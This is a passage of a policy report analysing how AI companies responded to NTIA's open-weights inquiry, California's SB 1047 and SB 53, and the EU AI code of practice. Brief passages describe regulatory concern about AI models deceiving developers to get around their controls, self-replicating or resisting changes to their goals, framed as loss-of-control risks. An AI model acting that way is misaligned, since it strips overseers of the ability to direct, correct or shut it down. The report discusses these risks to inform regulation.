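Microsoft (2024) also recommended judging releases by marginal risk, but made an exception for CBRN weapons. It reasoned that wide distribution mainly makes a harm more likely, because more people have the chance to cause it, but that the harm from CBRN weapons could be so great that the breadth of distribution would not change what the government should do. A model with certain capabilities "could trigger specific obligations," such as a license for the model or for the computers running it, or limits on its export. The relevant agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons, would define those capabilities.

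This is step 4, and it partly avoids the moving-baseline problem because the duty depends on what the model can do, not on how it compares with the previous one. The duty would also apply to closed models, including Microsoft's own. The main limit is that an agency must first define the capability and then find it in a model. The word "could" also leaves Microsoft room to oppose any particular rule.

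Such a license would work for open weights only if developers needed it before release. Afterward, a regulator could still inspect large data centers, but it would have no practical way to license every private computer that held a copy. Microsoft acknowledged that developers cannot "take back" released weights, and suggested releasing models in phases so that developers could notice problems while few people had access.

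Elsewhere in the comment, however, Microsoft said that directly regulating open-source development was "likely to hamper open research and innovation," and preferred rules on harmful and high-risk uses. It also noted that software counts as "published," and so escapes export controls, only if the developer places no limits on its distribution. A developer whose license prohibits dangerous uses could therefore face stricter export rules than one who adds no conditions. Microsoft asked NTIA to make sure that the government did not penalize developers for such precautions.

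### Regulation as the most severe risk

Answers to NTIA's question about the most severe risks showed the sharpest contrast in the docket. Hugging Face named non-consensual intimate imagery, such as fake nude pictures of real people, as the most serious and pressing risk. It added that the most worrying models were far too small to meet the government's definition of dual-use, and that a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. This was a notable admission from a company whose business depends on open models, and also a criticism of the inquiry's scope. NTIA later agreed that people were making such images with models below its size limit.

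In response to NTIA's question about severity, Meta wrote that "the most severe risk" would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept developing and adopting them. Meta answered this question together with one about differences in access between countries, which explains some of the emphasis. But it gave no other answer about severity, although it discussed weapons, privacy and cyberattacks elsewhere.

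Meta argued that developers around the world build on whichever good models are freely available. If American companies could not release theirs, it said, developers would turn to foreign models, and it listed competitors from China and the United Arab Emirates. The United States would then lose economic growth and influence over technical standards, and the models in common use might reflect censorship or the interests of hostile governments. As precedents, Meta cited unclear US rules on dealing with the Chinese company Huawei, which it said had discouraged American firms from helping to write 5G standards, and early export controls on encryption, many of which the government later reversed because they were counterproductive.

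Parts of this are persuasive. Restrictions have downsides that an honest analysis must count. GitHub also argued, correctly, that an American ban does little to stop criminals from using AI if equally capable foreign models are available. Meta's evidence that such models existed came largely from their developers' own claims, but those claims were plausible, and Chinese companies have since released very strong open models.

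The ranking is harder to defend because Meta called the loss of American leadership more severe than any misuse of a model without estimating either one. A slower economy and a weaker position in standards bodies are serious, but a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. To justify putting the loss of leadership first, Meta would need to show that such an attack was very unlikely or that open weights would barely contribute to it, which it could not do with its phishing example.

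The encryption precedent is also imperfect. Strong encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so wide access made most of them safer. The same may be true of many AI models, but not of one that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Meta's argument against acting alone depends on other countries acting differently, so it also supports seeking international agreement on the most dangerous capabilities.

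Another argument for restriction that NTIA recorded is that rival governments can download American weights. Releasing the weights may spread American technology and values, but it also gives a competitor a free starting point. Meta considered the spread of technology and values the larger effect, but it offered no measurement of the benefit to competitors.

| Company | Danger it conceded | Government action it accepted | Main objection or limit |
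|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Catastrophic misuse is possible; attackers can remove safeguards | Support for testing science and public resilience | Assess only very expensive models |
| Meta | Guardrails can be removed, and nobody can recall weights | Common standards, then federal legislation | US restrictions would be the most severe risk |
| Microsoft | CBRN capability could justify action however few people have the model | Possible licensing or export limits for such models | Regulate uses, not open-source development |
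| GitHub | Malicious users gain something from open weights | Open safety tests and research | Evidence does not support restrictions |
| Hugging Face | Fake intimate imagery is the most pressing risk | Policy aimed at particular uses | Marginal risk is less certain for other harms |

In its concession, GitHub distinguished between governments, which can build their own models, and smaller groups and individuals, who may not be able to. Open weights could therefore make a real difference to smaller attackers. Based on the evidence available in March 2024, GitHub still opposed restrictions, and it argued that people's experience with open models would help society prepare for misuse.

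### NTIA's decision to monitor

In July 2024 NTIA recommended against restricting open weights "at this time." It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks of a class of models substantially outweighed the benefits. The government could, for example, limit the release of weights or require a license before release.

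The companies got the result they wanted, largely on their own reasoning, but no promise that it would last. NTIA also wanted the government to require audits of some closed models where it had the legal power, because closed models give early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway." Commenters' estimates of its length ranged from six months to a year and a half, while Meta said no general estimate was possible.

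An appendix shows how the thresholds might work, using a grid for a model that helps someone make a weapon. One axis is how much training the person needs, from a specialized doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon using legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA offered this as an illustration, not a recommended threshold. It is the report's best answer to the problem of the moving baseline, because both axes describe what a person can do in absolute terms.

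The plan depended on officials who could run such tests, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Six months later President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report.

### How the evidence had changed by 2026

NTIA based its decision partly on a statement that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did. Within a year, leading developers were no longer confident that this was true of their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that their models would enable an attack. Both also relied partly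 on filters running on their own servers, which would not prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone could download.

NTIA had also set aside loss of control, explaining in a note that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. That reason for postponing the subject no longer applied by late 2026, when agents were often completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more and the best open-weight models were only some months behind the closed ones.

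OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Following the advice it had given NTIA, it tested the larger model by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company rated below "High" in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have increased biological capability slightly, which OpenAI judged acceptable. The test was much more demanding than anything most developers had done before a release. The comparison with o3 came close to setting a fixed limit, while the comparison with other open models used a baseline that moves as competitors release new ones.

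Meta later moved toward keeping its models closed. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights. Meta had reserved the right to keep some models closed in its comment to NTIA, so this did not contradict its earlier position. It had given both safety reasons and business reasons for doing so, the latter including the prospect of models that cost more than $1 billion to train. The decision on Muse Spark could have rested on either.

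## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: catastrophic harm accepted, liability contested

While NTIA was deciding to monitor open-weight models, California legislators were considering binding duties for developers of the most expensive models, open or closed. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. A year later he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by Wiener.

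Few of the companies and associations that wrote to California officials denied that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The commenters mostly objected to the duties the bill imposed to address that risk, especially holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

### What SB 1047 required

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to others that performed about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer that could not make this determination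 had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and follow a written safety plan.

Developers would have found this determination hard to make, because they can test what a model can do only once it exists. Legislators later replaced it with a duty of reasonable care in the version they passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

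| | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Statement to the state | Safety certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the attorney general |
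| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| State body | A new Frontier Model Division | A new Board of Frontier Models in an existing agency |

The final bill also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. It defined four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a CBRN weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
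- the same amount of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This was a marginal-risk test, but its baseline excluded other covered models, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. Allowing that excuse was the main weakness of the test in the open-weight debate.

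Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a redacted safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. It also could not stop employees from reporting dangers to the state. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

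A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could owe a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

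### Who should answer for a misused model

On May 8, 2024, SIIA (2024) and nine other associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and TechNet, wrote that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm." They said a developer could not foresee, let alone block, every harmful use of its model. Companies had made a similar argument to EU officials about deployers, but it is weaker for catastrophic harm. An employer that uses a hiring tool unfairly can pay compensation and change its practices, while a terrorist who has killed thousands of people is unlikely to do either.

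Anthropic (2024) took nearly the opposite view in a July 23 letter. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But developers can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

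Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for models that run on the developer's own servers. If a developer releases the weights, attackers can remove the model's refusals, so withholding the weights may be the only effective measure. This explains much of Meta's opposition. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a June letter from Rob Sherman, the executive who had testified to the House of Lords. Sherman shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely but objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist. According to CalMatters, Meta also argued that developers would release fewer open models if they feared blame for what others did with them.

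The bill's supporters answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could openly release any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. Meta could accept that description and still object, because a developer unsure of its test results would have a strong reason to keep the weights private. Whether that incentive is a flaw in the bill depends on how dangerous the model might be.

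Mozilla (2024) described safety as a shared responsibility and wanted it divided in a tailored and proportionate way. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (2024) complained in their veto request of "perpetually uncertain liability." This was a reasonable concern, since courts judge reasonable care partly by an industry's normal practice, and AI developers had little settled practice. Anthropic answered that the published protocols would gradually create that practice.

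Some opponents exaggerated the duty of reasonable care. In August, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They quoted members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control" what users do. Reasonable care does not require complete control, and a developer that had tested its model properly could have argued that it met the standard even if an attack succeeded.

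Anthropic thought liability should appeal even to people who doubted the danger, because a skeptical company could still skip precautions if it accepted the legal risk. But the threat of a lawsuit is a limited deterrent, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and damages from a successful biological attack could far exceed that. This is an argument for enforcing safety standards before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic mostly opposed such enforcement, arguing that nobody yet knew the right standards.

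### Startups and the size threshold

Investors argued that the bill would hurt small companies. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim Wiener disputed. CalMatters traced the claim to the bill's perjury provision, which applied to developers who lied to the state about a model's design or testing. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener published a letter accusing Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements."

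Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that executives faced a real danger of prosecution, because they would have to swear to uncertain predictions, such as the size of the harms a model might enable, and could be charged over something they left out. The firm expected lawyers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the certifications less informative. The legislature removed the perjury provision later that month.

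Wiener had also said that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The firm answered that many AI startups had raised more than that, but the amount a startup raises is not the cost of one training run. The firm then counted three existing models, including GPT-4, above a threshold of 3×10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, and these three were not made that way, so the relevant threshold for them was 10^26.

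The firm had a better argument about "derivatives," because the July text set no minimum for some modified copies. The firm concluded that anyone who altered a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The final bill is clearer, defining a developer as someone who trains or fine-tunes a model above the thresholds, so a startup that made small changes to someone else's model would not have had a developer's duties.

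Other critics predicted that the threshold would cover too little. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor might train an equally powerful model six months later without reaching $100 million. This criticism is stronger, because if prices fell by a third, a $120 million training run would cost $80 million, and the law would no longer cover a model just as dangerous.

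SIIA and the other associations objected to using model size at all, because a smaller model could be riskier than a larger one. They called the dangers of "small but malicious models" very real. No threshold could satisfy both the associations and the investors, because covering small, dangerous models would mean regulating more startups.

### Whether the danger was theoretical

NetChoice and its co-signers were unusual in disputing the hazard itself. They called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical" and said nobody had misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. That puts them at step 2 on the four-step scale.

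The groups were right that no such attack had occurred, and Anthropic also called these catastrophes hypothetical. But waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a law meant to prevent the first. The groups also cited a study that found language models "cannot learn independently" and therefore pose no existential threat. That finding bears at most on loss of control, because a model can explain to a person how to make a weapon without learning independently.

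The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed both this August letter and the May letter with SIIA. In May it called the dangers of small models very real, and in August it called the harms in the bill theoretical. The group could reconcile these positions by arguing that only large models were safe, but it didn't do so in either letter. It more likely signed whatever opposed the bill, so its signature is weak evidence of what its members believed about the danger.

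In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) said that, based on its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts, serious misuse could occur within as little as one to three years. Nine months later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution, but they fit that forecast better than they fit NetChoice's description.

### Whether a state should act

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day as Anthropic's second letter and opposed the bill almost entirely because California would enforce it. OpenAI accepted that CBRN risks needed managing, but said federal agencies had the expertise and could deal with the international consequences. It warned that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists, and thought states could instead address problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

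The point about expertise is a good one, because much of what governments know about weapons is secret and few people understand both weapons and AI. But OpenAI named no federal duty it would accept, even though it had told NTIA a year earlier that it supported licensing. It endorsed three bills in Congress, which it said would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and train workers. Its position on catastrophic risk was between step 3 (voluntary measures) and step 4 (a binding duty), much as it had been in its evidence to the House of Lords.

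According to Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied in a press release that OpenAI had not criticized any specific provision. That is mostly fair. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new board, but it objected to a state overseeing them.

Anthropic agreed that, in theory, national security belonged with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It suggested that California use the technical guidance that Anthropic expected from the AI Safety Institute. Wiener told startup founders that he had no confidence in federal action, and warned that the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI had relied on that order, among other federal measures, in its letter. President Trump revoked the order five months later, which also weakened the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint about duplicating federal efforts.

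The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) also preferred national rules. Its August 6 letter did not dispute the hazard, but said developers could not certify a model as safe when someone else might remove its protections (NVCA, 2024). It criticized the requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, although a16z had quoted a newer standard from the bill four days earlier. NVCA and the R Street coalition also used almost the same sentence to predict harm to innovation, California's economy and American leadership. These letters show broad opposition, but they are weaker evidence that each group had examined the bill independently.

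Andreessen Horowitz went further and argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars a state from burdening interstate commerce far out of proportion to the local benefits. The firm called those benefits "essentially nil," reasoning that federal law already punishes people who build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. But such laws punish the attacker and give a developer little reason to make its model harder to misuse. If SB 1047 had prevented even one attack, the benefit would have been large. No court decided the question, because the bill never took effect.

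CalMatters reported that Google predicted the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. This objection concerns the bill's economic effects and doesn't show what Google thought of the hazard. Wiener recalled that technology companies had also predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, but none occurred.

The table compares six of the letters.

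| Letter | Disputes the hazard? | Disputes the threshold? | Disputes developer responsibility? | Disputes California's role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA and others, May | No | Yes, size is not risk | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, July | No | No, but wanted power to raise it | No, if the developer's safety plan was at fault | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No, but said existing law covers it | Yes | Yes | Yes, on constitutional grounds |
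| NVCA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | Yes |
| NetChoice and others, August | Yes | Yes, too vague | Yes | No |

Several also disputed whether anyone knew enough to write safety standards. SIIA and its co-signers wanted to wait for NIST to finish its work, and a16z said auditors had no standard measures to apply. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but concluded that companies should write their own plans and face consequences if those plans failed.

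### Testing that companies had already promised

The bill's supporters pointed out that leading developers were already doing similar tests. Large AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models, and 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Supporters reasoned that a law requiring the same thing should add little burden for companies that meant to keep these promises.

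Wiener wanted a legal duty because nobody could know who would run these companies in five years, or how much pressure they would face to make a profit. Anthropic gave the more immediate reason that some companies had no such policy, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

Companies that made these promises could still sincerely oppose SB 1047, because the bill added yearly audits, a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and financial penalties. A company could intend to test its models and still not want a jury to decide whether it had tested them well enough. But Meta had made both sets of promises, so its complaint about missing standards raises the question of what it had promised to test against.

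Whistleblower protection drew much less public criticism. CalMatters found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about it in their lengthy letters. The subject was awkward for the industry because current and former OpenAI and Google employees had just asked for more protection. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, alleged that Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the approval OpenAI's safety procedures required. He said the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

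CalMatters describes Microsoft as one of the large opponents of SB 1047. A year earlier, Microsoft had proposed licenses for highly capable models, which would have let a regulator block a release in advance. SB 1047 required no license. Microsoft might have wanted a national regulator or a higher threshold, but its opposition makes its earlier support for licensing look less firm.

### What Anthropic's conditions changed

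In its July letter, titled "Support if Amended," Anthropic promised to back SB 1047 if legislators made all the changes it requested. It wanted the state not to judge the content of safety plans before any harm occurred, and to hold a developer partly responsible if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. Legislators had amended the bill by late August.

| Anthropic's request | Result in SB 1047 |
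|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Make the quality of a safety plan count in deciding liability | Accepted |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Accepted |
| Publish redacted safety plans instead of filing them with the Division | Accepted |
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Partly accepted; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
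| Leave the content of safety plans to companies | Partly accepted; the bill listed required subjects and kept audits |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Rejected |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Rejected |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

The evidence that Anthropic's letter influenced the bill is stronger than for most comments. Anthropic made specific requests, legislators adopted several within weeks, and the company described the result as "halfway" between its version and the original. But others had attacked the same provisions, and Wiener had already said he was open to abolishing the Division, so the letter was probably one of several causes.

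The changes removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster. In return, Wiener got a cautious letter from Anthropic, which said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Anthropic had warned in July that it might not support a partly amended bill. Conditional concessions like this let a company weaken a bill without committing to support it, but Anthropic still offered more support than OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft did.

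### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said that there was a problem to solve, that California had a role in regulating threats to national security, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. On these points he sided with Wiener against NetChoice and OpenAI.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that a model's size does not determine its risk. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he warned that this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how a system was used, so it would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic functions but exempt a small model that made critical decisions with sensitive data.

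SIIA and its co-signers had made the same argument about size in May. They may not have persuaded the governor, since experts had raised the point too, but their objection suited a governor who accepted the danger and wanted a reason to reject this particular bill.

The argument that small models can also be dangerous supports amending the bill more than vetoing it, because the state could cover them as well, and leaving large models unregulated protects nobody. Newsom argued that a poorly targeted law might reassure people without making them safer, and might slow useful research.

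Newsom's point about use fits some hazards better than others. The risk of discrimination depends heavily on whether a model ranks job applicants or recommends films. But a general chatbot that can explain how to make a pathogen, the kind of weapons hazard the bill addressed, is dangerous wherever someone can reach it, so "high-risk environment" does not describe the problem. Newsom asked for a framework based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing, and appointed experts to propose one. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

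### What legislators cut from SB 53

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. Smaller companies that train such models have fewer duties, but they too must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

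SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. Legislators narrowed it further in September 2025. The earlier provisions described below come from a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the committee's September list of cuts.

| | Before the late amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
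| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Catastrophic casualties | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks | A model conducts or assists in one | A model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Stolen model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if someone is killed or injured |
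| Assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general could make them | Only the legislature can |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

Lowering the casualty threshold made the bill broader, but almost every other change made it narrower. The change on stolen weights is hard to defend. If a foreign government stole a model in March and used it in an attack in October, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical incident until people had been hurt. An early report would be far more useful, because the state could still warn potential targets.

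The cyberattack definition has a similar gap. A criminal who used a model to plan and direct an attack on a power grid would be providing human oversight, so the definition would exclude the attack even if it caused billions of dollars in damage. SB 1047 had covered models that gave precise instructions for such an attack. Legislators did keep one important warning sign. Even if no one has been hurt, a company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

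SB 53 also has a stricter marginal-risk test than SB 1047. Information counts as publicly available only if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Developers therefore can't use a competitor's model of any size as the baseline.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The dispute shows that when each company writes the promises it must keep, vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. The state's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so there is little official evidence yet of how well the law works.

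### Why the second law met less resistance

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer among SB 53's registered supporters in September 2025, alongside unions, child-safety groups and organizations concerned with AI risk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on neither side of the committee's list, which was a change from 2024 but did not amount to support.

BSA, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill overlooked small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and repeated their 2024 phrase "small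 but malicious models." The experts Newsom had appointed agreed with them about small developers.

Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. It also wanted to stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. SB 53 met many of Anthropic's requests that had been rejected in 2024. It allowed 15 days for incident reports, left contractors out of the whistleblower rules, exempted lawful federal activity and let companies decide what their safety plans contained.

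But SB 53 lacked the stronger liability, or other hard incentive, that Anthropic had called essential to making companies' plans effective. In August 2024, Anthropic had warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 does penalize a company for breaking its own plan, but the maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. In its endorsement, Anthropic also said regulators should be able to update rules as AI changed, a power the late amendments had taken from the attorney general.

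Most companies had already accepted the danger in 2024, so a change of mind about it cannot explain much of the shift. The duties changed far more. Under SB 1047, a developer could have faced tens of millions of dollars in penalties, and a court could have judged its safety work after a disaster. SB 53 mostly required developers to publish a plan and follow it. Newsom's expert report also gave SB 53 political support that SB 1047 had lacked. After the main federal order was revoked, companies that had asked for federal rules instead found it harder to argue that California should wait.

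## The EU code of practice, 2024 to 2026: which dangers count as systemic

The European Union gave developers a list of dangers to assess, whereas California's SB 53 lets each developer decide what its safety plan contains. Companies argued through the winter of 2024 to 2025 about what belonged on the EU list.

The list of systemic risks is part of the code of practice for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk." The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on a model. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

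It is unclear whether discrimination meets this definition. Discrimination violates a fundamental right, and a biased model can pass its bias on to thousands of products. But small, old models discriminate too, so a company can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

### Who wrote the code and what signing it means

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. They led four working groups involving nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia, according to Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office, the European Commission unit responsible for general-purpose models, coordinated the work. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on July 10, 2025.

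Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate compliance some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Even for signatories, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the final safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

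Companies had more leverage in commenting on the code than on an ordinary law, because the code would have been nearly useless if no leading developer signed it. In early 2025, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation, according to the 2025 report *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, wrote the report with the German organization LobbyControl.

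Many of the companies' papers are public only because Germany's lobbying register publishes what lobbyists send to ministries and members of parliament. One of them, a joint paper by model developers, is marked "confidential" at the top of every page. Google filed it in February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

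### Four versions of the list

| Danger | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including misinformation | Compulsory if large-scale and harmful | Compulsory if harmful | Compulsory if harmful |
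| AI that automates AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Companies must consider it and decide whether it is systemic |

The final text defines the four compulsory dangers broadly. Developers must assess whether a model makes CBRN attacks or cyberattacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and list possible causes such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

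For each danger, a developer must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them in a document that the AI Office can read without redactions.

The companies put up little resistance to three of the four listed risks. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper that Google filed, asked for many changes, but its passage on the list of risks did not object to CBRN weapons, cyber offence or loss of human oversight. In October 2023 Google had told EU negotiators that nobody had identified a specific risk from general-purpose AI. By 2025 large developers, including Google, had published their own safety frameworks covering weapons and cyberattacks, so assessing these dangers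 would have added less work. Still, not objecting is a weaker concession than saying the dangers are real, and the paper warned that it might not fully express each company's views.

Hugging Face disagreed with the list for different reasons. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a post on the third draft, it complained that the drafters had kept two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency requirements that would have helped smaller firms. A year earlier, it had told NTIA that non-consensual intimate imagery was the most pressing danger from open models. The final code mentions such imagery only as an example of a risk to consider.

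In April 2025, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to make manipulation an optional risk instead of a compulsory one. It argued that manipulation is hard to measure in the model alone, because it depends heavily on how a company deploys the model, and that the AI Act already bans manipulative AI systems. However, the ban applies to systems that manipulate people and does not require developers to assess how well their models could do so. The drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list.

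### Discrimination and other rights

The joint paper had made almost the same argument about discrimination two months before. It said large-scale discrimination "is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities," depends on context and is especially difficult to measure at the model level. This continued the industry's argument from 2021 that deployers should bear the duties. On discrimination, the companies got what they wanted when the third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration."

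On the four-step scale, this puts the companies behind the paper at step 3 for discrimination in general-purpose models, because they did not deny the hazard but wanted assessment to be voluntary. They did not object to compulsory assessment for weapons.

The measurement argument is only partly convincing, because a developer can test for bias by giving its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Anthropic was already testing for social bias in 2023. Such tests miss some of the harm, but tests for manipulation do too, and manipulation stayed on the list.

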